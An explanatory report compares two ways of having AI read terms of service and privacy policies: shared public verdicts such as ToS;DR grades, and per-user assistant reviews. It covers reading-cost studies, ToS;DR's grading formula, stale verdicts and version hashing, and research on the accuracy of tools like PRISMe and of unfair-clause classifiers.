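# Shared Verdicts and Personal AI Review of Policies and Contracts

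## Why policies go unread, and two ways to have them reviewed

A standard-form contract is one that one side drafts and offers unchanged to everyone. A website's terms of service are an example, since customers click "I agree" without negotiating. A privacy policy, which lawyers also call a privacy notice, is usually a separate document that describes what personal data a company collects, how it uses the data and who else receives them. Hardly anyone reads either one. Language models can now read these documents for people. One careful review can go into a public database for everyone to reuse, or each person can ask an AI assistant to read the document afresh.

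Terms and privacy policies differ in legal force. The legal scholar Andrea Boyack writes in *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms* that most American courts presume a company's standard terms are the contract, and strike out a term only when they find it shockingly unfair. The legal standing of privacy policies is less clear. In *Privacy as Contract?*, which presents an article written with Woodrow Hartzog, Solove (2026) concludes from a small body of cases that a privacy notice is generally not enforceable as a contract unless the terms of service incorporate it, as most companies' terms now do. Solove suggests that the two documents are probably separate by historical accident. In the early days of online shopping, companies posted privacy notices to calm nervous customers, and the notices stayed separate from the terms. Anyone who wants to know what a company may do with their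 data therefore has to read at least two documents.

### How much there is to read

The classic estimate of the burden comes from McDonald and Cranor's 2008 paper, *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. They calculated how much time Americans would spend, and what that time would be worth, if every internet user read the privacy policy of each site they visited, once a year. They measured the policies of 75 popular websites, which ran from 144 to 7,669 words, and took 2,514 words as typical. At 250 words a minute, a policy of that length takes about ten minutes to read. They estimated that an average user visited 1,462 sites a year, so reading the policies would take 244 hours a year, with a range of 181 to 304, or about 40 minutes a day. Americans then spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. Pricing working time at twice the average wage and leisure at a quarter of it, they valued the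 reading time at $3,534 a year per person and $781 billion for the country.

The number of sites is the least certain figure in that calculation. The researchers had only weekly and monthly audience figures, so they applied the overlap between weeks to a whole year, and warned that it might not scale that way. If people return to the same sites month after month more than the researchers assumed, 244 hours is too high, though even a third of that would be about two working weeks.

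Skimming a policy saves less time than one might expect. In an online study with 212 participants, McDonald and Cranor timed people as they looked for answers in a policy. Finding one basic fact, the company's street address, took about six minutes. Answering five questions about a policy of some 2,500 words took a median of 23 to 24 minutes, more than twice the time allowed for reading it straight through, evidently because understanding the text takes longer than just reading the words.

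Records of what people actually do show that very few read the terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Because opening the licence takes almost no effort, they concluded that the obstacle is reading and understanding it. Their result also bears on the theory that a few careful readers keep sellers honest for everyone else. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes a cruder test by the software company PC Pitstop, which put a clause in its licence offering possible payment to anyone who read it and got in touch. Four months passed before someone claimed the $1,000.

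Terms and privacy policies are still long. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives word counts for the terms of 13 platforms, from 2,055 at Mastodon to 7,395 at Reddit. At McDonald and Cranor's reading speed, each would take between 8 and 30 minutes to read. Privacy policies vary more widely in length. The 91 e-commerce policies in *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) average about 1,943 words, but the shortest has 19 and the longest 11,761. According to Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode*, 74 versions of privacy policies from 11 AI providers average 3,346 words, about 53% more than general software policies of 2019.

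Large services also have many documents, so the length of one understates how much there is to read. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's public database of terms held 480 documents for 31 very large platforms and search engines. That is an average of about 15 each, though TikTok Shop had 47.

### Why people skip them

People leave policies unread for the obvious reason that reading them takes time, and companies have little incentive to make them shorter. Boyack points out that adding length to a printed contract costs money, while adding it behind a hyperlink is free.

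Even someone who reads a whole policy may not learn much from it. *Decoding the Legalese* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to break the privacy policies of 10,000 websites into individual statements about data. Of the statements that applied only to particular kinds of data, 56.5% were too vague for the model to work out fully which kinds. Model error may explain some of these cases, but when two of the researchers compared samples of the model's answers with human answers blind, they showed no statistically significant preference for the human answers on any item.

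Reading a policy may also achieve little. Solove notes that people often face a take-it-or-leave-it choice, so they can refuse a term only by giving up the service. Yongil Bae, a student researcher at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, adds that leaving is hard when a person's friends or customers are all on the same platform. Bae also separates two complaints that people tend to confuse, that a document is long and complicated and that it gives the company sweeping, one-sided power. Simplifying the document fixes only the first, so a useful review has to judge the terms as well as shorten them.

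### An example: Larkfile

Larkfile is a fictional photo-storage service. A parent uses it for family snapshots, and a wedding photographer uses it for clients' pictures. Both clicked "I agree" to the same terms of service, and neither noticed three clauses:

- **Arbitration.** A user with a complaint must take it to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and may not join other users in a class action.
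- **AI training.** The user gives Larkfile a licence to train AI models on every photo they upload.
- **Changes.** Larkfile may change the terms at any time by posting a new version on its site. It need not notify anyone, and a user who carries on using the service accepts the new version.

Clauses like Larkfile's are common. Stanford University (2025) reported on a study of AI developers' privacy policies, which found that six leading American companies train their models on what users type and that only some let users opt out. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that monitors the terms of AI platforms, listed both ChatGPT and Character.AI in April as training on user data and requiring arbitration with a class-action waiver. These examples are chatbots, however, and a monitoring firm's table is no substitute for the contracts themselves.

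### Two ways to review the same terms

Yonathan Arbel and Samuel Becher proposed AI "smart readers" a few years ago, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, in The Regulatory Review's *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*. A smart reader would tailor its explanation of a contract to the individual, such as a teenager or a sophisticated buyer, and would also score contracts so that people could compare them. These two functions have since developed into separate models of review, which can be distinguished by three questions.

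| | Shared verdict | Per-user review |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the document? | One reviewer or team, once for each version | Each person's own AI assistant, afresh every time |
| What is kept? | A lasting record of the document, the version and the judgment | At most that person's own conversation with the assistant |
| Who can see it? | Anyone, including the company and other people's software | The person who asked, and perhaps the firm that runs the assistant |

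A shared verdict is a published assessment of one document, made once and reused by many people or programs. It may be a grade for the whole text or a single finding, such as "Larkfile's users give up the right to sue in court". ToS;DR, a volunteer project that grades websites' terms, publishes such verdicts. A database of verdicts is a commons when a community maintains it and anyone may use it under an open licence.

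Each verdict applies to a single document because companies are not consistent across their documents. In Bae's preliminary results, a platform's rank for one-sidedness in its privacy policy barely predicted its rank in its terms of service. The version matters just as much. If Larkfile posts new terms tonight, yesterday's verdict becomes a stale verdict, meaning a verdict on a text no longer in force.

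In a per-user review, an AI assistant reads the document afresh for one person, usually taking that person's circumstances into account. The wedding photographer might paste in Larkfile's terms and ask whether it is safe to store clients' pictures there. In MediaPost's *Google Updates TOS, Google AI Gives It Thumbs Down* (2026), a columnist who normally ignores notices of new terms did roughly this, asking one of Google's own AI tools to read and criticise the company's updated terms.

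These definitions apply whether a human or a machine does the reading. An AI system can draft a shared verdict, and a friend with a law degree could do a per-user review. A borderline case would be a firm that has its assistant read Larkfile's terms once, stores the result privately and serves it to all its customers. The result would be reused on the scale of a shared verdict, but without a public record.

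### The argument for sharing

1. **Everyone gets the same text.** Larkfile does not negotiate. The parent and the photographer accepted identical clauses, so work done to establish what a clause means for one of them does not need repeating for the other.
2. **Many users can split the cost of one careful review.** Suppose a lawyer charges $2,000 to go through the terms properly. No one would pay that to store holiday photos, but across a million users it comes to a fifth of a cent each.
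3. **People find errors that are public.** If a published verdict misreads the training clause, then a user, a rival reviewer or Larkfile itself can spot the mistake and have it corrected for everyone at once. Nobody outside the conversation can correct an error in a private chat.
4. **Readers can hold a named publisher to account.** Someone put their name to the verdict. They have a reputation to lose, and there is a dated record of what they told people.

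It follows, on this argument, that people should review each document once, with care and in public, and reuse the result.

### The argument for personal review

1. **What matters depends on the reader.** The training clause may strike the parent as a worry about children's faces. For the photographer it may mean a breach of contract with every client. A single grade cannot tell both of them what they need to know.
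2. **Reading has become cheap.** The case for splitting the cost dates from a time when reading took human hours. An AI assistant has the hours. Birch (2026), in *There's No Such Thing As "Small Print" Anymore*, makes the point about car insurance: people have no time to read and compare all the policies, but bots do.
3. **Separate readings avoid a single point of failure.** If one assistant misreads the arbitration clause, one person gets bad advice. When a shared verdict contains the same mistake, everyone who relies on it gets the bad advice together.
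4. **There is no central database to poison.** To poison a database is to put false entries into it on purpose. A company that wants a better grade, or a vandal who wants to cause trouble, has an obvious target in a shared database and no equivalent target in millions of private conversations.

By this argument, each person should have their own assistant read the document when they need an answer, and nobody needs to keep a central record.

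The two lists conflict directly only over cost and error. Their other points are compatible: Larkfile's terms can be identical for everyone and still matter differently to the parent and the photographer. If an assistant can read the terms for almost nothing, splitting the bill saves very little, unless checking, rather than reading, was always the expensive part. A mistake in a shared verdict reaches everyone, but anyone can correct it, while a mistake in a private review reaches one person and may never be discovered. Which is worse depends largely on whether separate assistants make different mistakes. If a million assistants all misread the arbitration clause in the same way, their users are no better off than if they had shared one bad verdict, and there is no public entry to correct.

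## How a shared verdict is made, stored and reused

Hugo Roy began the legal analysis for ToS;DR ("Terms of Service; Didn't Read") in the summer of 2012, according to the project's *About Us* page, and volunteers still do most of the work. The project publishes its methods, including the formula behind its grades, so anyone can trace a verdict from a contract clause to a browser icon.

### From a clause to a grade

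A program called a crawler first copies a company's terms and policies from the web into Phoenix, the site where volunteers review them. A volunteer reads a document, highlights a passage and attaches it to a "case", a standard statement such as "The terms for this service are easy to read". ToS;DR's *Phoenix for Beginners* calls the passage and its case together a "point".

ToS;DR has already rated each case as good, neutral, bad or a blocker, meaning extremely bad. A volunteer therefore only has to decide whether Larkfile's terms contain forced arbitration, not how bad it is. This makes points easier to check and lets people compare services. Volunteers still have to choose the right case carefully. One neutral case covers terms that a company may change at any time as long as it notifies users. Larkfile doesn't have to notify anyone, so a volunteer who picked that case for its changes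 clause would make Larkfile look better than it is.

A curator, who is a trusted contributor, then reviews each new point and can approve it, decline it or ask for changes, which the volunteer has two months to make. Curators normally cannot approve their own points. Approved points count towards the service's grade, and ToS;DR shows the grade on its main site once curators judge that they have covered the service comprehensively.

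The rule for turning points into a grade, as ToS;DR's *Developer Platform* gives it for September 2025, begins with a balance:

balance = good points − bad points − (3 × blockers)

The grade then comes from a series of tests, in this order:

1. A service with no points gets no grade (N/A).
2. A balance of −10 or lower, or more blockers than good points, means an E.
3. Otherwise, three or more blockers, or more bad points than good ones, means a D.
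4. Otherwise, a balance below 5 means a C.
5. Otherwise, a service with any bad points gets a B.
6. Only a service with no bad points and no blockers gets an A.

Suppose curators have approved 12 good points about Larkfile, 8 bad ones and 1 blocker. The balance is 12 − 8 − 3 = 1. Larkfile avoids an E because its balance is above −10 and it has more good points than blockers. It avoids a D because it has only one blocker and fewer bad points than good. Its balance is below 5, though, so it gets a C.

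That C is fairly stable. If a curator removed the blocker, the balance would rise to 4 and the grade would stay the same. It would take four more good points to reach a B, or five more bad ones to fall to a D.

A C can also mean that volunteers have not found much yet. A service with four good points and nothing bad has a balance of 4, so it gets the same grade as Larkfile. The requirement for comprehensive coverage should keep most half-finished reviews off the main site, but readers cannot tell from the letter alone whether the terms are mixed or the review is incomplete.

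The grade also adds up points from all of a service's documents, though each point is a shared verdict on a passage in just one of them. Bae's preliminary results suggest that a company's privacy policy is a poor guide to its terms of service, so anyone who cares about only one of the two would do better to look at the individual points.

### DocBot and the limits on AI

ToS;DR uses a machine-learning tool called DocBot to find passages that might deserve a point. Its developers fine-tuned language models, or trained them further on examples, so that each could decide whether a passage is evidence for a particular case. ToS;DR runs 123 of these models every week on newly added documents. When a model finds a match, DocBot submits a point with a confidence score, and a curator reviews it like any other.

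DocBot began with 19 cases, which it ran over every English document in the database. ToS;DR introduced the tool to curators in a notice titled *A wild Docbot appeared*. One contributor who replied had the impression that DocBot made the most mistakes on waivers of moral rights, such as an author's right to be credited, and that its main problem otherwise was overly long quotations. When curators reject a point, the developers use the rejection to train later versions.

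If DocBot finds the same case in two of a company's documents, curators may approve both points. Under the published formula, a bad clause that appears in both documents could therefore lower the company's score by two.

ToS;DR has also set limits on its use of AI. It will not publish official grades or points that no human has reviewed, use generative models to summarise privacy policies directly, or use machine learning in its analyses without publishing the technical details and the code.

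The ban on direct summaries makes human review more practical. A DocBot point consists of a quotation and a standard statement, so a curator can check it by reading a few sentences. To check a free-form summary, the curator would have to read the whole policy. But this review catches only false alarms. If DocBot misses Larkfile's arbitration clause, it submits no point for a curator to review, and nobody notices the omission until someone reads the document.

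### Too few curators

By May 2026, ToS;DR had about 5,000 points awaiting approval. ToS;DR's *Temporarily auto-approving points made by trusted Staff members* (2026) reports that a single trusted staff member had made them all and that the number of consistently active curators and staff doing reviews had fallen to one. At two minutes a point, clearing the queue would take a volunteer about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work.

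ToS;DR relaxed its rule that a second person must approve every point. Since 18 May, a point made by a trusted staff member within the previous 60 days is approved automatically if nobody objects for seven days. Curators can still decline it afterwards. ToS;DR called the measure temporary, but its *Announcements* listed no notice ending it as of mid-November.

This does not break the project's AI policy, because a person read the clause and wrote the point, but it weakens the check on that person's mistakes. Someone who reuses the data may not notice, since the documented format has no field that distinguishes points a curator approved from points that went through because nobody objected.

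Current coverage is harder to establish. A sample response in ToS;DR's documentation, with data from 2021, gives a total of 7,390 services. That total counts database entries, including the ungraded examples shown with it, so fewer services had finished reviews.

### How other people and programs use the result

Contributors agree to publish their work under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 3.0. Anyone may copy and adapt the data, including for profit, if they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms.

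Programs get the data through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software request information from another. A shopping app could search for Larkfile by name, retrieve its grade, and list the points behind it. Website owners can also display the grade as a badge. Researchers reuse the points too. In *Did I really agree to that?*, Dodge used them to train models that label individual sentences in policies.

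Most individual users probably see the grades through the browser extension. It downloads a list of all rated services and their web addresses, so when the parent visits Larkfile, the extension looks up the grade on the parent's own computer. It contacts ToS;DR only when the parent opens it for details, and then sends only the site's domain. ToS;DR therefore does not receive a record of every site a person visits. However, the downloaded list can be out of date until the extension fetches a new one.

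The download page for the Firefox version of ToS;DR's extension, *Terms of Service; Didn't Read*, lists 13,396 users. That count excludes people who use other browsers or see the data through another program. Still, it is far below the million users at which a $2,000 review of Larkfile's terms costs almost nothing per user.

### Keeping a verdict with the right text

Companies can change their terms often, and a verdict on the old text does not update automatically. On Phoenix, ThePainofTOS's point *Archives of their agreements are provided so that changes can be viewed* gives a service called PURE credit for keeping its old terms online. The passage quoted as evidence lists at least six versions dated between January 2025 and May 2026, or about one every three months.

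ToS;DR has had trouble with stale verdicts. When its developers prepared a copy of the database to train DocBot, they found about 3,000 points whose quotations no longer matched the stored text. They thought this was probably because the crawler had since fetched a changed version. Phoenix records where a quotation starts and ends by counting characters, so a new paragraph near the top of a document can make the recorded positions of all the quotations below it wrong. The developers searched for the quoted words and found about 1,000 of the quotations elsewhere in the text. They left the other 2,000 out of the training data.

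Even those figures leave out some stale verdicts. For example, Larkfile could keep its AI training clause word for word but add a section that lets users opt out. The quotation would still match, but a point warning that training is compulsory would now be wrong.

ToS;DR began working with Open Terms Archive, which has published the history of companies' terms since 2020, to keep better track of versions. NLnet's *TOS;DR OTA backend* describes a grant, from October 2022 to October 2024, to replace ToS;DR's poorly maintained crawler and private database with the archive's public records. Outsiders could then check a point against the text the reviewer saw.

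Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* explains that software downloads each document several times a day and saves a snapshot of the page. The software then extracts the terms themselves, leaving out menus, advertisements and cookie banners, and filters out details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links. If the remaining text differs from the last recorded version, the software saves a new one. The project also keeps the original snapshots, so if someone discovers that the software has been cutting off the last page of Larkfile's terms, they can correct the instructions and extract the full text from the old snapshots.

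People outside ToS;DR also use these records. UFC-Que Choisir, a French consumer organisation, used them to find that a major online service had removed a mandatory clause. Open Terms Archive's *Impact Statistics* reports that the service put the clause back in less than five days.

Open Terms Archive stores its versions in Git, a system programmers use to track changes to code. Git labels each saved state, called a commit, with a cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and in practice two different texts should never share one, even if they differ by only a comma.

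A link to a commit therefore leads to one exact text, even if the company has since replaced it. ToS;DR's *Partnership between Phoenix and Open Terms Archive* gives as an example a link to a commit containing Facebook's privacy policy. Open Terms Archive also links to commits in its reports on changes. For example, its February 2026 note on Telegram's new ban on data scraping links to the commit that shows the added words.

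However, a commit's hash depends on the date, the person who saved the change and the other files in the archive as well as the document, so two commits can have different hashes even when Larkfile's terms are identical in both. To check whether today's terms are the ones a reviewer read, a program should hash only the cleaned text and compare the result with the hash stored in the verdict.

Matching hashes mean the wording is the same, but a changed hash may reflect only a corrected typo. Throwing out every verdict whenever the hash changes would waste a lot of good work, and relying on quotations alone would miss Larkfile's new opt-out. When the hash changes, a sensible system would mark the old verdict as possibly stale and show a curator the lines that differ. The curator could then confirm the verdict for the new version or replace it.

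The move to the archive has been gradual. ToS;DR now has its own collection there, intended for English-language documents from any service it has reviewed. The plan was for Phoenix to keep using its own crawler for services whose terms the archive does not yet hold.

### What a reusable verdict should record

Someone who reuses another reviewer's verdict needs enough information to tell whether it applies to the text in front of them and whether to trust it. The table lists six pieces of this information, with an invented example for Larkfile and what ToS;DR's documentation and sample records show.

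| What to record | Example for Larkfile | In ToS;DR's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the document | The hash of the cleaned terms of service | A text-version field for each document, which may be empty |
| Date | Reviewed on 3 December 2026 | Dates when someone created and last updated the point |
| Jurisdiction | Terms for customers in the United States | No separate field |
| Quoted clauses | The sentence granting the AI training licence | Quotations on Phoenix, but no separate field in the current API |
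| Criteria | The case, and the grading rule of September 2025 | The case, but not the version of the grading rule |
| Reviewer | The person who wrote the point and the one who approved it | The author's name on Phoenix, but no names in the API |

Jurisdiction belongs on the list because companies often write different terms for different countries. Larkfile might require arbitration in the United States but leave the clause out of its European terms. A verdict on the American text would then needlessly alarm a reader in Germany. Open Terms Archive deals with this by giving each collection a defined scope. Its dating collection, for example, covers 25 services in English for the European Union and Switzerland.

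The criteria matter because a grading rule can change while the letters stay the same. ToS;DR's editing site still describes a method older than its 2025 formula. In the older method, each point gets a score from 1 to 10 and the service's grade depends on the average. A "C" means something different under each rule, and nobody can tell which rule produced it without a record.

Naming the reviewer would also help with the backlog. If each point came with a record of who had approved it, or that nobody had objected within seven days, developers of other programs could choose whether to show it. An app for casual browsing might show every approved point, while a service for businesses might require approval from two named people.

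### When a cached answer becomes a shared verdict

A company can create a shared verdict without intending to publish one. Suppose a browser add-on asks a language model to review the terms its user is viewing. Each review costs the maker a little money, so the add-on caches the answer, or stores it for reuse. The photographer asks about Larkfile on Monday. When the parent asks about the same page on Tuesday, the add-on shows the photographer's answer.

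The add-on has delivered a shared verdict, though the parent may believe that an assistant has just read the terms. Storing an answer for the photographer's own later use would not have this effect. But if anyone can install the add-on and retrieve the stored answer, the add-on's maker has in practice published that answer.

Nobody has vetted this verdict, but it still counts as a shared verdict because the definition does not require vetting. The add-on shows why sharing and checking need separate names. Its maker saves by reusing the verdict, but no curator checks it and there is no public entry that somebody could correct. If the model misread the arbitration clause on Monday, everyone who asks later gets the same mistake until the stored copy expires.

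The add-on could also show the parent an answer to the wrong question. If the photographer asked whether the terms allow storing clients' pictures, the stored answer won't address the parent's problem and may reveal something about the photographer's business. And if the add-on files its answers by web address, it will keep showing Monday's answer after Larkfile posts new terms at the same address.

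A more careful design would store only a general review, without personal details, and file it under the hash of the text. If the text changed, the add-on would find no matching entry and ask for a new review. It would also show the date and the model's name, tell the parent that the review was reused, and provide a public page where anyone could inspect and dispute it. The review would still be machine-written and unvetted, but people could see that and correct it.

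AI companies also use caching, which lets them save a model's initial processing of a long document and reuse it when many people ask about that document. This does not create a shared verdict, because the model still writes a new answer to each person's question. The parent and the photographer each get a per-user review.

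## How an assistant reviews a document for one person, and how accurate it is

When the wedding photographer asks an AI assistant about Larkfile's terms, the assistant has to find the right text, pass it to a language model and produce an answer that suits a photographer. It can go wrong at each stage, and research on two systems shows where. The first, PRISMe, is a browser extension that rates the privacy policy of each site a person visits and answers questions about it in a chat. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann tested it with users in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), then examined its errors and tried to reduce them in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2026). The second, described by Kalvakuntla, Tang and colleagues in *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026), labels a policy paragraph by paragraph before it explains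 anything.

### From a web page to an answer

PRISMe first loads the policy page and removes everything except the policy. In a test on the 100 most visited sites in Germany, it retrieved 67 policies correctly. If it finds fewer than 200 words, it shows a question mark instead of a rating. Retrieving only part of a policy is worse because the result looks complete. During the user study, PRISMe fetched only part of four policies, so it gave 13 incomplete answers. Users can display the text it fetched, but someone who has never read a policy is unlikely to notice that a section is missing.

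The text then has to fit into the model's context window, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can process at once. PRISMe used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts 128,000 tokens. The longest policy in the study, PayPal's, had 41,249 tokens, so PRISMe could submit every policy whole.

The Smart Privacy Policy Assistant splits the policy into paragraphs and list items instead. For each one, a language model chooses labels from a fixed list, such as data sharing or retention, and marks the passage as ambiguous if no label clearly fits. Researchers usually score this kind of work by precision, the share of a system's findings that are correct, and recall, the share of the relevant clauses that it finds. F1 combines the two scores and is low if either one is low. Kalvakuntla and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.76 for the full system, 0.66 without the splitting, and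 0.68 for a language model that only summarised the policy.

However, if Larkfile takes a training licence in section 4 and lets users opt out in section 12, a model that sees the split document one paragraph at a time cannot connect the two.

The assistant then rates the document. PRISMe prompts GPT-4o to act as a data protection expert who sits on an ethics council, choose criteria that suit the site, and score the policy on each from 1 to 5. PRISMe shows a green smiley if the average is above 3 and a red one if it is below 2.5. Some participants found the ratings hard to compare because the model chooses new criteria for each site. The Smart Privacy Policy Assistant scores risk from 0 to 100 under a stricter rule that finding another clearly harmful practice can never lower the score.

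PRISMe's ratings also depend on shared verdicts. Freiberger and colleagues set the cutoffs for green and red using 20 sites that ToS;DR had already rated, half good and half bad. PRISMe stores each rating with the text of the policy and makes a new one if the text changes. A new rating took about 20 seconds and a stored one about 4. In two of the three tasks in the user study, participants saw stored ratings, so the smileys were shared verdicts and only the chat was a per-user review.

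PRISMe is less personal than the smart reader that Arbel and Becher imagined. Its only settings are for the length and difficulty of its explanations, so they give the model no facts about the reader. The photographer would have to put those facts into a question, such as "I store clients' wedding pictures here. Can Larkfile train on them?" That requires knowing what to ask, so PRISMe helps by suggesting three questions at a time. When the user moves to another site, it offers the last question again so the user can compare answers.

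An answer should cite the clause it is based on. PRISMe originally quoted the policy only on request, and six participants suggested adding links to the relevant sections. The Smart Privacy Policy Assistant ties each explanation to a passage. As with DocBot's points, this lets readers check a warning quickly but doesn't help them find a clause the assistant missed.

### What the user studies found

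Freiberger and colleagues recruited 22 people in Leipzig and Chemnitz, aged 18 to 64. One was a data protection officer, and all said they rarely or never read privacy policies. They used PRISMe for about half an hour to look into a news site and PayPal, compare four online bookshops that charged the same price, and then explore sites of their own choice.

The participants asked 368 questions in total, ranging from 4 to 46 per person. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave PRISMe an average of 88.9 out of 100, where 68 to 70 is typical. All of them said the simpler language helped them understand the policies, and one called the tool a "translator".

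Participants who never open a policy asked an average of 17 questions about them, but they may have asked more than they would have on their own, because they were in a privacy study and a researcher had just shown them how the tool worked. The researchers didn't test what participants had understood, so someone with a clear but mistaken idea of PayPal's policy would have counted as a success. The study also had no comparison group that read the policies unaided or used another tool. With 22 people, it could identify common difficulties but couldn't measure how often the tool misleads people in ordinary use.

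Kalvakuntla and colleagues asked people to decide whether to use various services, with or without the assistant. They report that assisted participants understood data sharing and tracking better and made choices closer to their stated preferences, in about the same time as unassisted participants. However, they do not give scores, the number of participants or the name of the language model, so readers cannot tell how large or reliable the benefit was.

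### Wrong answers and missing answers

Freiberger and colleagues checked all 368 of PRISMe's chat answers and found problems in 60, or 16.3%. Only five contained invented information. One of these included the claim that outside auditors check whether PayPal follows its anonymisation policies, a detail that is not in the policy. Twelve answers left out relevant information, in addition to the 13 affected by missing text. Another 12 repeated the company's flattering language. For example, an answer about where TikTok sends data included the reassurance that it goes mainly to TikTok itself and "trusted partners". Eight answers were too general to be useful, and the other ten had various faults, such as misunderstanding the question.

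The researchers counted inventions somewhat leniently. When a policy did not address a question and the model answered from general knowledge, they did not treat the answer as invented if it was true, even though the user could not tell that it did not come from the policy.

After the study, the researchers rebuilt the chat using retrieval-augmented generation. With this method, the software splits the policy into passages and picks up to four that are most similar to the question, and the model has to base its answer on them. If the passages do not support an answer, the assistant tells the user. The researchers then asked the new version 339 of the original questions, leaving out those that depended on earlier conversation.

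The new version answered 196 questions, and 185 of the answers (94%) were correct and faithful to the policy. It invented nothing and no longer repeated the companies' self-praise. But it declined to answer the other 143 questions. The researchers considered 87 of these refusals right or at least acceptable, because the policy was vague or did not cover the matter. In 13 more cases, part of the policy was missing. In most of the remaining 43, the software had picked the wrong passages or the question required reading the whole policy. For example, it could not answer a question about security measures, although the policy listed firewalls, encryption and access controls.

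The change removed the inventions but needlessly left about one question in eight unanswered. The researchers suggest detecting questions that need the whole policy and giving the model the full text for those.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of the original mistakes. It would still miss any paragraph that the software failed to fetch or retrieve.

### How well models match legal experts

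PRISMe's researchers judged its answers themselves. A more demanding test is to have people with legal training answer a fixed set of questions, then check whether a model's answers match theirs.

Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025), in *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies Like Lawyers?*, built such a test from the privacy policies of 162 companies, along with their terms of use and any other documents the policies incorporate. Two law students independently answered 64 multiple-choice questions about each company and highlighted the text they relied on. The options included "The policy is silent", since silence can matter legally. One of the researchers then reviewed the students' answers, and where the students still disagreed, both answers were kept. A model scored well if it divided its confidence among the options in the same way the students' answers were divided.

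The tests used GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models have since replaced. Both did fairly well on simple questions, such as whether users give up the right to join a class action. They did only somewhat better than random guessing on questions about data sharing and security, where several clauses modify one another. Success on one question didn't predict success on another, even on a similar topic. A tool that reliably finds the arbitration clause in Larkfile's terms might therefore still misread the rules on sharing photos.

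The law students similarly agreed most about dispute resolution and less about what companies do with data, and they felt less confident about the questions on which they disagreed. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in the policies, and a better model will not remove it. On such questions, an assistant would do better to say that the text supports two readings than to pick one.

More recent models do well on a related task. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in January 2026 but no longer the latest, on the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including WhatsApp and Temu. One task was to check whether each policy contained the disclosures that Article 13 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires when a company collects personal data.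 The models' F1 scores ranged from 85% to 94%, depending on the model and the prompt, while a specialised tool that predates large language models scored 48%.

The same researchers compared the models with experts' labels on ten older policies. For passages about sharing data with third parties, the models' average precision was 91% and their recall was 71%, which means that what they found was usually right, but they missed nearly three in ten of the items the experts had labelled. Some of those misses may be matters of opinion, since human annotators also disagree.

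### Spotting unfair clauses

For terms of service, researchers often use data from CLAUDETTE, a project in which legal experts labelled clauses as fair or potentially unfair under EU consumer law. One version has 9,414 clauses, of which 1,032 (11%) were labelled potentially unfair.

*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several OpenAI models classify these clauses without training examples. It also tested BERT, a much smaller and older language model, after fine-tuning it on labelled clauses. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) reports the most recent result, published in November 2026, from testing Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 350 clauses. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the scores and sample sizes in the two papers.

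| Model | Tested by | Share of clauses that were unfair | Unfair clauses found | Fair clauses wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Juttu and colleagues | 11% | 89% | 26% | 44% |
| o3-mini | Juttu and colleagues | 11% | 91% | 15% | 58% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Juttu and colleagues | About half | 89% | 12% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Badhe and Tiwari | About half | 95% | 41% | 80% |

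Most of the gap between BERT's F1 of 89% and o3-mini's 58% comes from the mix of clauses in the samples. When only 11% of clauses are unfair, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than right ones. If o3-mini kept the same error rates on a sample that was half unfair, its F1 would also be about 89%.

Real contracts are closer to the 11% mix. In a contract with 100 clauses, 11 of them unfair, GPT-4o would find about 10 of the unfair ones and wrongly flag about 24 others. o3-mini would raise about 13 false alarms. The parent would rarely miss a bad clause, but would have to work out which of the 23 or 34 warnings mattered, and might soon start ignoring them all.

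GPT-4o and o3-mini are now outdated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is newer, but it is a small, cheap model, and Badhe and Tiwari ran it with reasoning turned off. They also chose fair clauses that contained typical contract wording, which made the test unusually severe, so the 41% figure is probably an overestimate for ordinary terms. The result is a better guide to what a cheap assistant might do than to the limit of the best models of late 2026.

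With only the official definitions of unfairness in its prompt, the small model wrongly flagged about half of the lawful clauses that limit a company's liability or describe the scope of its service. Badhe and Tiwari then had a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, study the small model's mistakes on 480 labelled clauses and write 11 rules, with exceptions to check before deciding that a clause is unfair. On the test clauses, the rules raised the small model's F1 from 80% to 86%, correcting 46 mistakes and introducing 9 new ones.

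A tool can score high on this test without determining what a clause means for a particular reader. CLAUDETTE's labels, which follow EU law, mark mandatory arbitration as potentially unfair, so a tool that uses them would flag Larkfile's arbitration clause even for a customer in a country whose courts would enforce it.

### Policies that contradict themselves

Some policies contain a promise that is contradicted by practices described elsewhere in the same document. An assistant that finds only the promise will give a reassuring answer and support it with an accurate quotation. Retrieval could make this more likely, because the question "Do you sell my data?" closely resembles the sentence "We do not sell your data" but may not resemble a later paragraph about advertising partners.

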